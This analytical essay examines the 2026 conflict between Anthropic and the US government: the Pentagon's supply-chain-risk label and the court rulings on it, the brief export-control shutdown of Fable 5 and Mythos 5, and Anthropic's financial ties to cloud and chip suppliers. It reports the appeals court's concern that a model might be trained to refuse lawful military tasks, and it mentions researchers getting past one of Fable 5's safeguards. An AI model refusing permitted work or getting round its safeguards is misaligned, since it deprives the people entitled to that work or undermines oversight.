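American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts of their later dispute, most of which both sides accepted in court. The department could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and in offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the department did with the model.

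In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a condition of all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

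If the US government were a single actor that wanted good military AI and freedom to use it, it would have had two sensible options: keep accepting the limits, as it had for two years, or take up Amodei's offer and change suppliers. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth seemed close to changing suppliers. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised them.

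He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label the company a "supply chain risk" and bar it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other agency. Under the first law he used, that label means an adversary might sabotage or subvert a national security system. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without limits. Lin later pointed out that a company essential to national security is hardly a threat to it. The two are still compatible as bargaining threats, because each makes refusal worse for Anthropic.

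Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. The next afternoon, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies like the Defense Department six months to do so. Just over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

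### Agencies that left and agencies that came back

Most agencies obeyed quickly. On the same day, the General Services Administration, which buys for other agencies, suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The next day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. State Department staff received an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic as soon as possible, "[p]er POTUS". The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. Nothing suggests that these agencies had complained about Claude before, so their conduct fits the realist view that a government can impose one policy on its departments when it wants to.

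The Defense Department was less consistent. On 2 March Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, wrote a four-page memorandum calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". Hegseth signed the formal label the next day. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and said, "I think we are very close here." Lin described this as "two separate courses of action" within the government, in which some officials sent messages aimed at a deal while Hegseth and Trump announced penalties.

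In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Senior White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together on it. According to news reports that Lin cites, the Office of Management and Budget was preparing rules so that agencies could use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun to deploy it. NASA had cut off at least some of Anthropic's services only weeks earlier. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which was then removing Claude from its systems.

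These agencies were not necessarily defying the president. On 26 March Lin had suspended his order and Hegseth's first label. According to MeriTalk, after a second court declined to suspend a separate label in April, Anthropic could not take part in Defense Department contracts but could still work with other agencies. Lin's injunction did not require any agency to seek a new Anthropic model, but several did. Even Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" in May and said the whole government was handling it, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a partisan site's summary of his interviews with CNBC.

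### Two labels and two courts

Hegseth had labelled Anthropic under two laws, and the company had to challenge them in different courts.

| | First label | Second label |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 act on supply chain security |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Suspended the label on 26 March | Left the label in force on 8 April |
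| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September |
| What the court thought had prompted the label | Anthropic's public criticism | The failure of the contract talks |

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other AI model whose workings users cannot inspect, and that Anthropic could not access a model after the department had installed it. Its remaining claim was that the company was not trustworthy, which the department's own memorandum based largely on Anthropic's statements to the press. Lin added that the department was free to choose another supplier.

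The second law covers anyone who might sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it, and the appeals court held that this requires no malice. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so the department could reasonably fear that it would train a future version to refuse military ones. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the relevant question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, is less sure that the two rulings are consistent, because the appeals court saw "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the label, whereas Lin thought the statements were a main cause.

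The label therefore still applies to the Defense Department's work, including work its contractors do for it, but the rest of the government may use Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the court to grant the request, because the full court has overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

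Meanwhile the department has mostly replaced Claude. In September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that the rest would follow within weeks (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute. On 20 November he told CNBC that the department did not use Claude for "war activities", Freedom Bunker reports.

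### Making an example, or several agencies with different jobs

The single-actor account doesn't explain why Hegseth and Trump did far more than change suppliers unless the state had another goal, such as deterring other companies from setting conditions. A state with that goal might punish Anthropic publicly while continuing to negotiate in private, since a later deal on the government's terms would still deter other suppliers. Lin thought the evidence plausibly showed that officials would have made a quiet deal once they had punished the company. The two courses of action she described are therefore weaker evidence of a divided government than they first appear.

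This repair also implies that a state making an example of Anthropic would have refused similar limits to Anthropic's rivals. But OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Defense Department within hours of the break with Anthropic. In July it said that its defence contracts allow no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance or "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If that description is accurate, the department accepted limits from OpenAI that look much like those it had rejected from Anthropic.

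Perhaps the department cared less about the limits than about who would interpret them. Hegseth told Amodei that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Michael testified that Anthropic's leaders had said in a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. OpenAI says companies should help inform such decisions but not make them alone. A state acting as a single actor could have accepted OpenAI's terms and refused Anthropic's because it wanted the final word, but outsiders cannot tell how different the terms were without seeing both contracts.

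The agencies' interest in Mythos is harder to explain this way. A state that wanted to deter other suppliers would have held out for a concession before asking for Anthropic's next product, and Anthropic had conceded nothing. Treating the government as several actors explains it better. Hegseth's office was defending its authority over military decisions, while agencies responsible for computer security wanted the best tool for finding flaws. On this account, agencies should return to Anthropic when its models suit their work, even while the Defense Department's leaders keep denouncing it, which is roughly what happened between April and November.

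### Rival staff who took Anthropic's side

OpenAI gained a customer from Anthropic's trouble, as an analyst would expect from the payoff *x* − *ry*. But some of its employees supported Anthropic in court. Thirty-eight people from major AI companies filed a brief in San Francisco arguing that the government's measures would discourage debate among the people who best understand how AI could go catastrophically wrong. In Washington, employees of OpenAI and Google filed another brief "in Their Personal Capacities", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

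The companies' leaders were on poor terms at the time. In an internal memo that reached the press in early March, Amodei called OpenAI's safety arrangement with the department "safety theater" and described much of its messaging as lies. The employees' support therefore shows that a lab's staff may disagree with its management about whether a competitor's loss is good news.

The brief is weaker evidence against the assumption of self-interest. Signing it was a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a job, and the 38 signers are a small fraction of these companies' staff. They also had reason to fear that a government that could blacklist Anthropic might do the same to their employers. Trade associations of government contractors expressed that fear in their own brief. OpenAI itself could have welcomed both the contract and a ruling that limited the government's power over AI companies.

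### What the refusal says about Anthropic

Fudenberg and Koh's model of profit-seeking firms suggested a demanding test of self-interest: whether a lab will give up revenue to prevent harm that wouldn't reduce its own profits. Anthropic's refusal comes close to meeting that standard, because people under surveillance or in the path of an unreliable weapon would have suffered most of the harm. The company told the court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

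When the talks began, however, Anthropic risked only a contract of up to $200 million, which might have been worth losing to protect its reputation with customers and recruits. Hegseth's ultimatum put far more at risk, and Anthropic gave the same answer two days later. Either the company valued something besides profit, or it expected the courts to strike down the penalties, or it thought its reputation was worth more than the penalties would cost. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in May, but that doesn't settle which explanation is right, because its leaders could not have counted on it in February.

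Cyert and March's view of the firm as a coalition suggests another explanation. Anthropic told the court that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". Staff who joined because of that purpose might have left if the company had dropped them, so even executives who cared only about money would have had reason to keep the limits. If this is what happened, Anthropic should be firmest on the commitments its staff care about and more flexible on the rest. It did give way on most of the department's other demands, but a company that sincerely objected to only two uses would have done the same.

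### From launch to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both are the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against misuse and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work.

Trouble had been building for weeks. The administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, for access to the earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) repeats these details from the Washington Post, which also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera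 and Nolan that the company quickly cut off a global telecommunications firm when the government asked.

Other officials apparently raised no objection to the launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government had also helped to test the safeguards beforehand. If these reports are right, the NSA wanted to restrict a model that other parts of the government were helping to prepare for release. The NSA had reportedly begun using the earlier Mythos in April. It gathers intelligence from computer networks as well as protecting them, so it had reason to want such a model for itself and to keep it from others.

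After the launch, researchers at Amazon reported getting past one of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government. The table gives the sequence of events in Eastern Time. The later dates come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date and time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Jassy mentions the finding on a White House call about something else. Officials refer him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two speak that day. | Two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon, in Herrera and Nolan |
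| Thursday evening to Friday morning | At least five other companies call senior officials. | Unnamed sources, in Axios |
| Early Friday 12 June | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model. | An unnamed official, in Axios |
| Friday, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. | An unnamed Anthropic source, in Axios |
| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | A letter imposing export controls arrives. | Anthropic |
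| Friday, by 10 p.m. | Both models are offline. | Herrera and Nolan |
| Sunday 14 June | Anthropic's senior technical staff are in Washington for talks. | An unnamed source familiar with Anthropic, in Herrera and Nolan |
| Tuesday 16 June | The talks end without agreement. | Herrera and Nolan |
| Friday 26 June | The government lets a set of American organisations use Mythos 5. | Anthropic |
| Tuesday 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls. | Anthropic |
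| Wednesday 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide. | Anthropic |

Several departments were involved. Bessent was leading the response to Mythos because cyberattacks could threaten the financial system, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had the legal power over exports and signed the letter. Trump had announced the February ban himself, but Herrera and Nolan do not describe any decision by him in June, so his approval of the order is inferred from the seniority of the people involved.

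### Two accounts of the same Friday

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's account under his own name. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and that officials asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, but Amodei refused. According to Sacks, the administration then acted reluctantly, and its decision had nothing to do with the Pentagon dispute. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model*, adds that officials described the controls to Politico as a last resort, and that Bessent reportedly told Amodei on one call that he was making a bad decision. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness".

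Anthropic said the letter gave no specific security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company considered the finding narrow and reported that, in its tests, less capable models, including some from other companies, could produce the same results. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the head of a security firm, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it.

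The accounts conflict most over how much warning Anthropic received. An official described hours of requests early on Friday, while a source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both could be true if officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before explaining how serious they thought the problem was. Semafor also reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the method. Nolan notes that Semafor could not establish what evidence the suspicion was based on, and that Anthropic denied officials had ever raised it.

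### How an export rule shut a model off at home

Under US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it (a "deemed export"). Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get approval before making either model available to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. A Canadian engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office would therefore have needed approval to use a model she had helped build.

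The letter did not forbid Americans in the United States to use the models. Anthropic withdrew them from everyone because the order took effect immediately, with civil and criminal penalties for breaking it, and the company had no other sure way to comply that evening. It could not reliably check nationality in real time, and knowing a user's location was not enough, because giving a foreign student in Texas access counts as an export. Many people also reach Claude through other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for clients, warns that the rule can apply to internal tools and automated systems that send requests to a controlled model.

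Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order stood on "very shaky legal ground", partly because Congress did not design these powers for models that people use over the internet without receiving a copy.

Closedness fails here in a way that the race models don't allow for, because the deemed-export rule divided Anthropic's workforce and customers along national lines. For this purpose, the law treated Anthropic's foreign staff as if they were abroad, even though many of them were in the country.

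### The terms of release

The government relented in two steps. On 26 June it approved Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Four days later it lifted the controls on both models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports the conditions from a letter by Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

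Anthropic also added a safeguard that blocks the reported method in over 99 per cent of cases, though it blocks more harmless requests than before. The company said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within Lutnick's own department, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. It promised government testers earlier access to powerful new models, along with staff and computing resources for joint research.

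The two sides described the result differently. Anthropic wrote of working towards a "voluntary" standard for the industry, while Lutnick announced that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (quoted in Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). A company whose product can become unavailable in an evening has good reason to treat such approval as compulsory. One unnamed person told Axios that the order had created "a de-facto licensing regime".

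### A more united state in June

Realists replied to Allison that governments settle their internal differences when the stakes are high, and the events of June support them. The Treasury, the Commerce Department, the NSA and the White House had different roles and probably different views. Yet within about a day of Jassy's call they produced one policy, and Anthropic could not use their earlier disagreements to get around it. A forecaster who treated the United States as one actor on Friday evening would have done well.

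Treating the state as a single actor would have worked less well a week earlier. A cautious state that knew the launch date should have objected before 9 June, when a delay would have harmed Anthropic and its customers much less. Trump had signed an order on 2 June setting up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government their models before release. The usual defence of the single-actor view is that Amazon's report gave the state new information. But if the NSA already wanted controls, the report may instead have helped one side win an existing argument within the government.

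If the finding itself changed the government's mind, evidence that weaker models could do the same should have reassured officials, but on Friday it did not. Their answer was that the same failure matters more in a more capable model. An administration official told Axios that other models did not reach the level Mythos had set, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government. A single actor could coherently hold that position, even if a quarrel between agencies produced it.

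Some critics suspected that the administration held a grudge against Anthropic. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for it, said he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against one company or extreme caution about security. Within weeks, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request, which a grudge against Anthropic would not explain. But Anthropic had received an order rather than a request, perhaps because Amodei had already refused a request, as Sacks claimed, or because the government trusted OpenAI more.

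Anthropic's conduct in June is also easier to predict. It had sued within days of the Pentagon's label, but it obeyed Lutnick's letter the same evening and negotiated. A profit-seeking company would comply because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and a lawsuit might keep its best product offline for months. A company that sincerely held Anthropic's stated principles would also comply, since Anthropic objected to the procedure but said that governments should be able to block unsafe models. Only the refusal in February helps to distinguish the two motives.

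The June order also bears on Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the scheme of deterrence by sabotage that might lead governments to restrain their own labs. Lutnick showed that the United States can stop people using a lab's finished models within hours. He did not stop Anthropic from training its next model, which a government would have to do to keep its side of a pause. The order also relied on Anthropic choosing to comply quickly, and it surprised foreign customers, which led politicians in Europe to call for less dependence on American suppliers.

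### Amazon's conflicting roles

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. It also supplies the company with cloud computing, sells access to Claude, received the earlier Mythos as a customer, and develops its own AI models. Each role suggests a different response to what Amazon's researchers had found. An investor would have told only Anthropic, especially before a share sale. A supplier that serves the government and has its own systems to protect might want officials to know, and a competitor might welcome the damage to Anthropic. An analyst therefore can't predict Amazon's response from its self-interest without specifying in advance how much each role counts.

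Amazon's stake should have given it a positive *k*, the weight a firm puts on its rival's profit, yet its call helped take Anthropic's best product off the market. Either the stake counted for less than Amazon's other interests, or Jassy did not foresee what would happen. The sources familiar with Amazon support the second explanation. They said the call was already in his diary, White House officials suggested he speak to Bessent, and he told Bessent he was worried about every leading lab's models. But people close to Amazon had an obvious reason to make the call look unplanned. An unnamed source told Politico instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

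After its warning Amazon stepped back from the negotiations, according to Herrera and Nolan, who also spoke to an Amazon engineer whose colleagues joked that the company had "snitched". Anthropic said Amazon still helped it and the government review Amazon's report. By the end of June Amazon was drafting a common scale with Anthropic, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious such findings are. Amazon's behaviour looks more like that of a large company in which security researchers, salespeople and investment managers each do their own jobs than like a campaign against Anthropic. Internal records could disprove this reading by showing that the people who manage Amazon's stake in Anthropic had a say in Jassy's call. It is also uncertain how much that call mattered, because at least five other companies called too, and nobody has said publicly which companies they were or what they wanted.

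## Who owns and runs the machines that labs depend on

Like Amazon, Google and Microsoft invest in Anthropic, rent it computers, sell access to Claude and develop models that compete with it. Microsoft also owns about a quarter of OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that AI needs), much of it from companies that sell rival models. The single-actor picture suggests a simpler arrangement, in which a lab trains its models on machines it controls and a rival with spare machines keeps them to itself.

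### The ties in late 2026

Anthropic had to disclose its ties to business partners before it sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares that belong mainly to "strategic business partners". Lichtenberg (2026) calculates in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* that the two companies paid roughly $51 billion for shares worth about $308 billion at the offer price. When the public sale closed, Anthropic (2026) announced that seven suppliers had bought $26 billion of non-voting shares alongside it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026) lists how much each supplier bought.

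Much of the money returns to the companies that supplied it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimum sums that Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their machines. Anthropic has also agreed to rent Nvidia chips from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which owns the rival lab xAI. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that these rental deals could cost $120.5 billion by 2029. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases totalled about $900.9 billion by the time its shares began trading, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Stock Jumps 38% In Nasdaq Debut After Record $107.3B IPO*.

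OpenAI has not published a prospectus, so its figures come from announcements and its partners' accounts. Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) reports Microsoft's current stake, which has shrunk since the restructuring. index.vn's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise partnership to end exclusivity* describes the deal with Amazon. Observer's *Anthropic Strikes Major Compute Deal With Google, Echoing OpenAI’s Chip Alliances* (2025) covers OpenAI's deals with Oracle, Nvidia and AMD. The terms of those 2025 deals may have changed since.

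| Partner | Tie to Anthropic | Tie to OpenAI | Own models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.6 per cent of shares (November 2026); at least $110.0 billion of cloud spending, May 2026 to April 2036 | Investment of up to $50 billion (February 2026); $38 billion cloud contract, plus $100 billion over eight years | Nova |
| Google | 13.4 per cent of shares (November 2026); at least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033 | Some cloud capacity since 2025 | Gemini |
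| Microsoft | $1 billion share purchase (November 2026); at least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to June 2033 | 24 per cent stake (September 2026); a further $250 billion of cloud spending (October 2025) | MAI |
| Nvidia | $10 billion share purchase (November 2026) | 10 gigawatts of computing power (2025); $30 billion investment (February 2026) | Nemotron |
| AMD | $2.5 billion share purchase (November 2026) | 6 gigawatts of computing power (October 2025) | None of note |
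| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion of computing power through 2029 | None | Grok |
| Oracle | None of note | $300 billion over five years (2025) | None of note |

Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have invested in both labs. Anthropic's most important supplier is harder to identify. The company calls Amazon its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* points out that Anthropic has promised Google more money over a shorter period. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* notes that the company doesn't disclose the split.

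### What the FTC found in the contracts

Officials at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had read earlier versions of these agreements. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to hand over information, using a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. In January 2025 its staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, which compares three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, Amazon's with Anthropic, and Google's with Anthropic.

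The staff found that the cloud companies had received large equity stakes and some rights to a share of revenue. They had also obtained, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted, control certain decisions or be an exclusive supplier. The labs had to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud, and the partners shared technical and business information. The staff thought these terms could leave other developers short of chips and engineers, make it costly for a lab to change clouds, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors could not get.

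The report did not conclude that any partnership was illegal. Andrew Ferguson, who became the commission's chair days later, dissented from part of it. The report also came before most of the commitments in the table and did not examine Nvidia's or Oracle's dealings with labs. Its list of contract terms is still a good guide to how it becomes unclear where a lab ends and its partners begin, and the 2026 filings show the sums now at stake.

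### Promises to spend

If Anthropic spends less than its minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. For example, if it moved work to another cloud and bought only $100 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would still owe Google $21.3 billion. Until Anthropic reaches the minimum, extra time on Google's chips adds nothing to what it already owes, so another cloud could match that price only by offering its service for free.

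The minimums probably change little at present. Anthropic says that demand for Claude exceeds its compute, and its computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 was $9.9 billion, or $39.6 billion a year at that rate. Sean estimates that the three minimums average about $34 billion a year. The minimums would start to matter if Anthropic stopped growing or deliberately slowed down.

A lab that rented computing by the hour could cut its largest expense when it paused training. Anthropic would still owe the minimum payments in its contracts. It could sell the idle capacity to customers, but Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. Customers might not buy that much from a lab whose models had stopped improving while its rivals' models had not. A race model can include this as a higher cost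 of pausing, but the cost would depend on contracts with companies that sell competing models.

Some of the investment also arrives only if Anthropic expands. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*, Amazon has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in $5 billion instalments, each tied to a computing capacity target. An executive who wanted to slow down would have to give up that money as well as the sales.

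### Exclusivity and the right to use a rival's model

Microsoft's rights over OpenAI go further than anything Amazon or Google has disclosed at Anthropic. Under the terms Microsoft (2025) published after the restructuring, it kept rights to OpenAI's model architecture and model weights (the trained numbers that make a model work) and became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. A competitor may therefore lawfully use the lab's most valuable product, whereas in Armstrong and colleagues' race model a team's capability never passes to a rival.

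Exclusivity has weakened faster. In October 2025, products that OpenAI developed with others and sold to programmers still had to run on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In April 2026, amended terms let OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud, although they normally appear on Azure first (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, had complained in an April memo that the partnership limited the company's reach among business customers.

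Amazon has neither a seat nor an observer on Anthropic's board, NDTV Profit reports. It can convert loans into shares only while its stake is at or below 12 per cent, and it chose not to waive that cap for the share sale. Converting all the loans would have raised its holding to 23.6 per cent, according to Lichtenberg, so Amazon evidently didn't want, or didn't think it wise, to own as much of Anthropic as it could.

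### What a landlord can see

Companies often buy Claude through an existing account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which bills them, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. These sales brought in 44 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. Anthropic warned investors that the arrangement gives the cloud companies "visibility into our pricing and commercial terms", and that they could also learn about its operations and computing needs and use that knowledge to compete with it.

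A supplier that installs a very large cluster for a lab knows roughly when the lab could train a much larger model. The FTC's staff treated access to this kind of information as a possible harm to competition, but it could be useful for an agreement to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint becomes harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide its progress. A rival that also supplies the lab's computing may learn of a new training run long before anyone releases a product. That depends on what the contracts let the cloud company's own AI researchers know, and outsiders can't see those clauses.

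### The cost of moving

Engineers have to adapt software to each family of chips, so a lab cannot easily move a training run from Trainium to TPUs. Anthropic built a system that assigns work to different chips in different clouds, and told investors that the system took "years of significant investment to build".

Chips that few others can use also affect how lenders and suppliers treat a lab. In October 2026 a group of banks and the investment firm Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of equipment from Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, and lease it to Anthropic. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* reports that if Anthropic stops paying and the equipment sells for less than 72.5 per cent of the outstanding debt, Broadcom must cover the difference. If $40 billion were outstanding and the machines sold for $15 billion,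 Broadcom would owe $14 billion. Andrew Giudici of the ratings agency KBRA said that TPUs are harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's chips because fewer customers can use them. Broadcom, which Anthropic depends on for equipment, could lose as much as $43 billion if Anthropic fails.

### Antitrust and the question of control

Competition authorities have mostly asked whether an investor controls a lab. In 2024, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that it could not review Amazon's or Google's partnership with Anthropic as a merger. In March 2025 it decided the same about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, because Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019 but had not since moved to full control. In the American case over Google's search monopoly, the Justice Department initially asked the court to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic,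 but dropped that demand in March 2025.

Anthropic told investors that its ties to the cloud companies have attracted antitrust scrutiny and could attract more. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC when it began its study, told Axios in November 2026 that the cloud companies' stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

Legal control is a poor measure of the influence that suppliers gain over labs through contracts. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, so they have no say in electing its directors, but they can still delay its access to machines, see its prices or favour their own models in their marketplaces. A lab can be legally independent and still have few practical choices about where to train its next model.

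### One chip and its five stages

Cloud providers have their own suppliers. Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip, announced in 2024, passes through firms in at least four countries before it reaches a data centre.

| Stage | What happens | Dominant firms |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out billions of transistors using specialised software | Nvidia, with software mainly from Synopsys and Cadence (all United States) |
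| Lithography | Machines print the finest patterns on silicon with extreme ultraviolet light | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker, with optics from Zeiss (Germany) |
| Fabrication | A factory repeats printing, etching and coating over many layers | TSMC (Taiwan), which also has a plant in Arizona |
| Memory | Stacks of fast memory supply the processor with data | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
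| Packaging | A factory joins processor and memory into one unit | TSMC, mostly in Taiwan |

The stages depend on one another. A lithography machine can print only a limited area at a time, so Nvidia makes each Blackwell processor from two large pieces of silicon that work as one. The processor is of little use without memory beside it, and packaging must connect the two closely enough to carry huge amounts of data. A shortage at any stage therefore limits the number of finished chips.

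Google, Amazon and AMD also have TSMC make their AI chips. Using four families of chips therefore protects Anthropic against trouble at one designer, but much less against a disruption in Taiwan. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic warned investors about this concentration and said that efforts to build enough advanced capacity elsewhere were still at an early stage.

Suppliers along this chain have also bought shares in Anthropic: Nvidia and Broadcom, which design chips, Micron, which makes memory, and a subsidiary of TSMC, the main manufacturer. TSMC's $500 million is small beside Google's $10 billion, and none of these shares carries a vote. But they give the suppliers a reason to want Anthropic to prosper, beyond the orders it brings them.

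In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) finds near-monopolies at every layer of AI supply and contrasts this with oil, which a country can buy from many sellers. Farrell and Newman's idea of a chokepoint fits chips better than oil, because a chip factory that loses access to ASML cannot buy the same machine elsewhere.

### Where the machines are and who owns them

A map of data centres can give a misleading idea of who controls them. In *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), Vili Lehdonvirta, Boxi Wu and Zoe Hawkins of the University of Oxford tried to improve on such maps by taking a census of the regions where the largest cloud companies rent out AI chips. They sorted countries by what the chips there could do. Some countries host chips suited to training advanced models, others have only chips better suited to running finished models, and many have no public cloud AI chips at all.

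In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu asked which country the machines are in, which country the cloud company comes from, and which country's firms designed the chips. The answers often differ. A European data centre may belong to an American company and contain chips that an American firm designed and a Taiwanese one made. According to Oxford figures that the New York Times published in June 2025, only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI, and American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 per cent of those that others could use.

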